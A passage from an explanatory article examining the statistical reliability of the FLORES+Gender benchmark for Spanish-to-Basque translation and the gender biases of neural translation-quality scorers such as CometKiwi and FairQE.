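Murillo and colleagues acknowledge that the sets are relatively small, which may make the results less reliable. Group size also affects which features appear to matter.

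The unmarked masculine may have the most significant results partly because the benchmark measures it most precisely. In English, sentences with several people have an average chrF++ effect of 1.07, more than twice that of the unmarked masculine, and its direction is even more consistent across systems. Yet only two of the 30 tests are significant, both for HiTZ. There are just 45 such sentences, compared with 110 others, whereas the Spanish set has about 218 sentences with an unmarked masculine and 145 without. If translations vary equally from one sentence to the next, the random error is about 65% larger in the English comparison than in the Spanish one.

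Halving the random error takes four times as many sentences, or about 1,450 in Spanish. FLORES+ doesn't have enough, since it contains only 1,012 sentences and FLORES+Gender already uses the ones with gendered references.

Machine translation could produce more sentences for FLORES+Gender, but the experience with Icelandic is discouraging. Three annotators in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* checked 250 examples from a machine-translated Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a common benchmark for language models, and none of them considered any example valid. They found no severe flaws in a sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted. Basque speakers would therefore need to write, or at least check, any new sentences.

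Language models also add noise because they can translate the same sentence differently each time. Murillo and colleagues warn that small changes to the prompt can noticeably change the output. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for several models but ran DeepSeek with its default settings. DeepSeek's TER effect for English names is one of the ten significant results, and a second run could make it larger or smaller.

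Overlapping labels make small groups even harder to interpret. The 363 Spanish sentences have about 378 labels in total, so some must have more than one. The sentence about the driver and the photographer, for example, mentions two people, and its *conductor* can be an unmarked masculine. If it has both labels, it counts towards both effects. A regression that includes all three labels would estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. The dataset is published, so other researchers could run one.

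### What the rewriting and the references may add

A sentence with an unmarked masculine was almost certainly masculine in the original Spanish, so its feminine version is the rewrite. The other sentences could originally have been masculine or feminine. The label therefore also separates sentences whose masculine version is the original from a more mixed group.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* notes that benchmark data often ends up in the text used to train models, which inflates scores. A system trained on the Spanish and Basque versions of a FLORES+ sentence would have an advantage on the original wording. For sentences with an unmarked masculine, the original is nearly always the masculine version, so this advantage would look like an effect of grammar. Comparing original with rewritten versions, instead of masculine with feminine, would show whether this happens.

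Even if a system has never seen the original sentence, the rewritten one can be less natural. A claim about the reputation of *las parisinas* is more unusual than one about *los parisinos*, so a system might translate it less well.

The Basque references could have a similar effect. *Ikertzaileak* means "the researchers", whatever their gender. For *las investigadoras*, a translator could write the same word or add *emakume* ("woman") to show that they are women. If only the reference or only the system's output includes *emakume*, the feminine version loses points. The masculine version doesn't carry this risk, because both the reference and the output will normally have the plain word.

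In a 20-word reference, one missing word adds five points to TER. NLLB-200's TER effect of 2.05 could therefore arise if its output and the reference differed by one word, such as *emakume*, in roughly 40% of the feminine versions of sentences with an unmarked masculine. A system that omits *emakume* loses part of the meaning, but one that includes it when the reference doesn't has arguably produced the better translation.

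### Whether neural scorers would be fairer

Neural scorers, models trained to predict human judgements of translation quality, are better than chrF++ and TER at recognising that two different wordings mean the same thing. Some need no reference translation, which would avoid the problem with *emakume*, but neural scorers have gender biases of their own.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 reference-free scorers on human translations from English into eight languages with grammatical gender. The translations came from MT-GenEval and GATE and differed only in gendered words. When the English did not specify gender, most scorers rated the masculine translation higher than the feminine one. Most also rated gendered translations above neutral ones.

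When the English sentence stated the gender, the scorers had to give the correct translation a higher score than the wrong one. CometKiwi 22, a widely used scorer, failed in 11% of cases, and its error rate was 1.7 times as high for women as for men. A larger version, CometKiwi 23 XXL, failed in 7% and made slightly fewer errors for women.

Context made the scorers more accurate but less fair. In one test, only the preceding text gave the person's gender, and Zaranis and colleagues gave the scorers that text either in English alone or with a machine translation. With the translated context, CometKiwi 22's overall error rate fell from 28% to 19%. Nearly all the improvement was for men, so the error rate for women, which had been slightly below the rate for men, became 6.7 times the rate for men.

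*FairQE* found the same preference in newer scorers. On sentences that did not specify gender, all five scorers it tested rated feminine translations lower on average in all six target languages. The difference ranged from 0.1% for MetricX 24 XL in Hindi to almost 10% for COMETKiwi 23 XL in French. For COMETKiwi 22 in Spanish it was 1.7%. The gaps in FLORES+Gender are also tiny, so even a slight preference could create or hide them.

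None of these experiments included Basque. The bias may be smaller there, because a scorer can't favour masculine endings in a translation that has none. But scorers also take the source as input, including gendered phrases such as *las investigadoras* or "her father", and *emakume* in the translation might also affect their scores.

Neural scorers that use a reference would still be influenced by how the team wrote the Basque versions. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested COMET, which reads the source, the translation and a reference, on 6,902 examples. The average score was 0.88 with the correct inputs, 0.84 with an unrelated source and 0.45 with an unrelated reference. Replacing the reference therefore lowered the score about ten times as much as replacing the source, even though the translation was still valid for its source.

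*FairQE* proposes a correction for scorers that work without reference translations. A language model writes versions of the translation in the other genders, and the scorer rates them all. The more the ratings differ without good reason, the more weight the final score gives to a second assessment by a language model instructed to ignore irrelevant gender differences. In Spanish, this reduced COMETKiwi 22's bias toward the masculine from 1.7% to 0.5%. In Basque, the method would often have nothing to compare, because the masculine and feminine versions of a translation are usually the same sentence.
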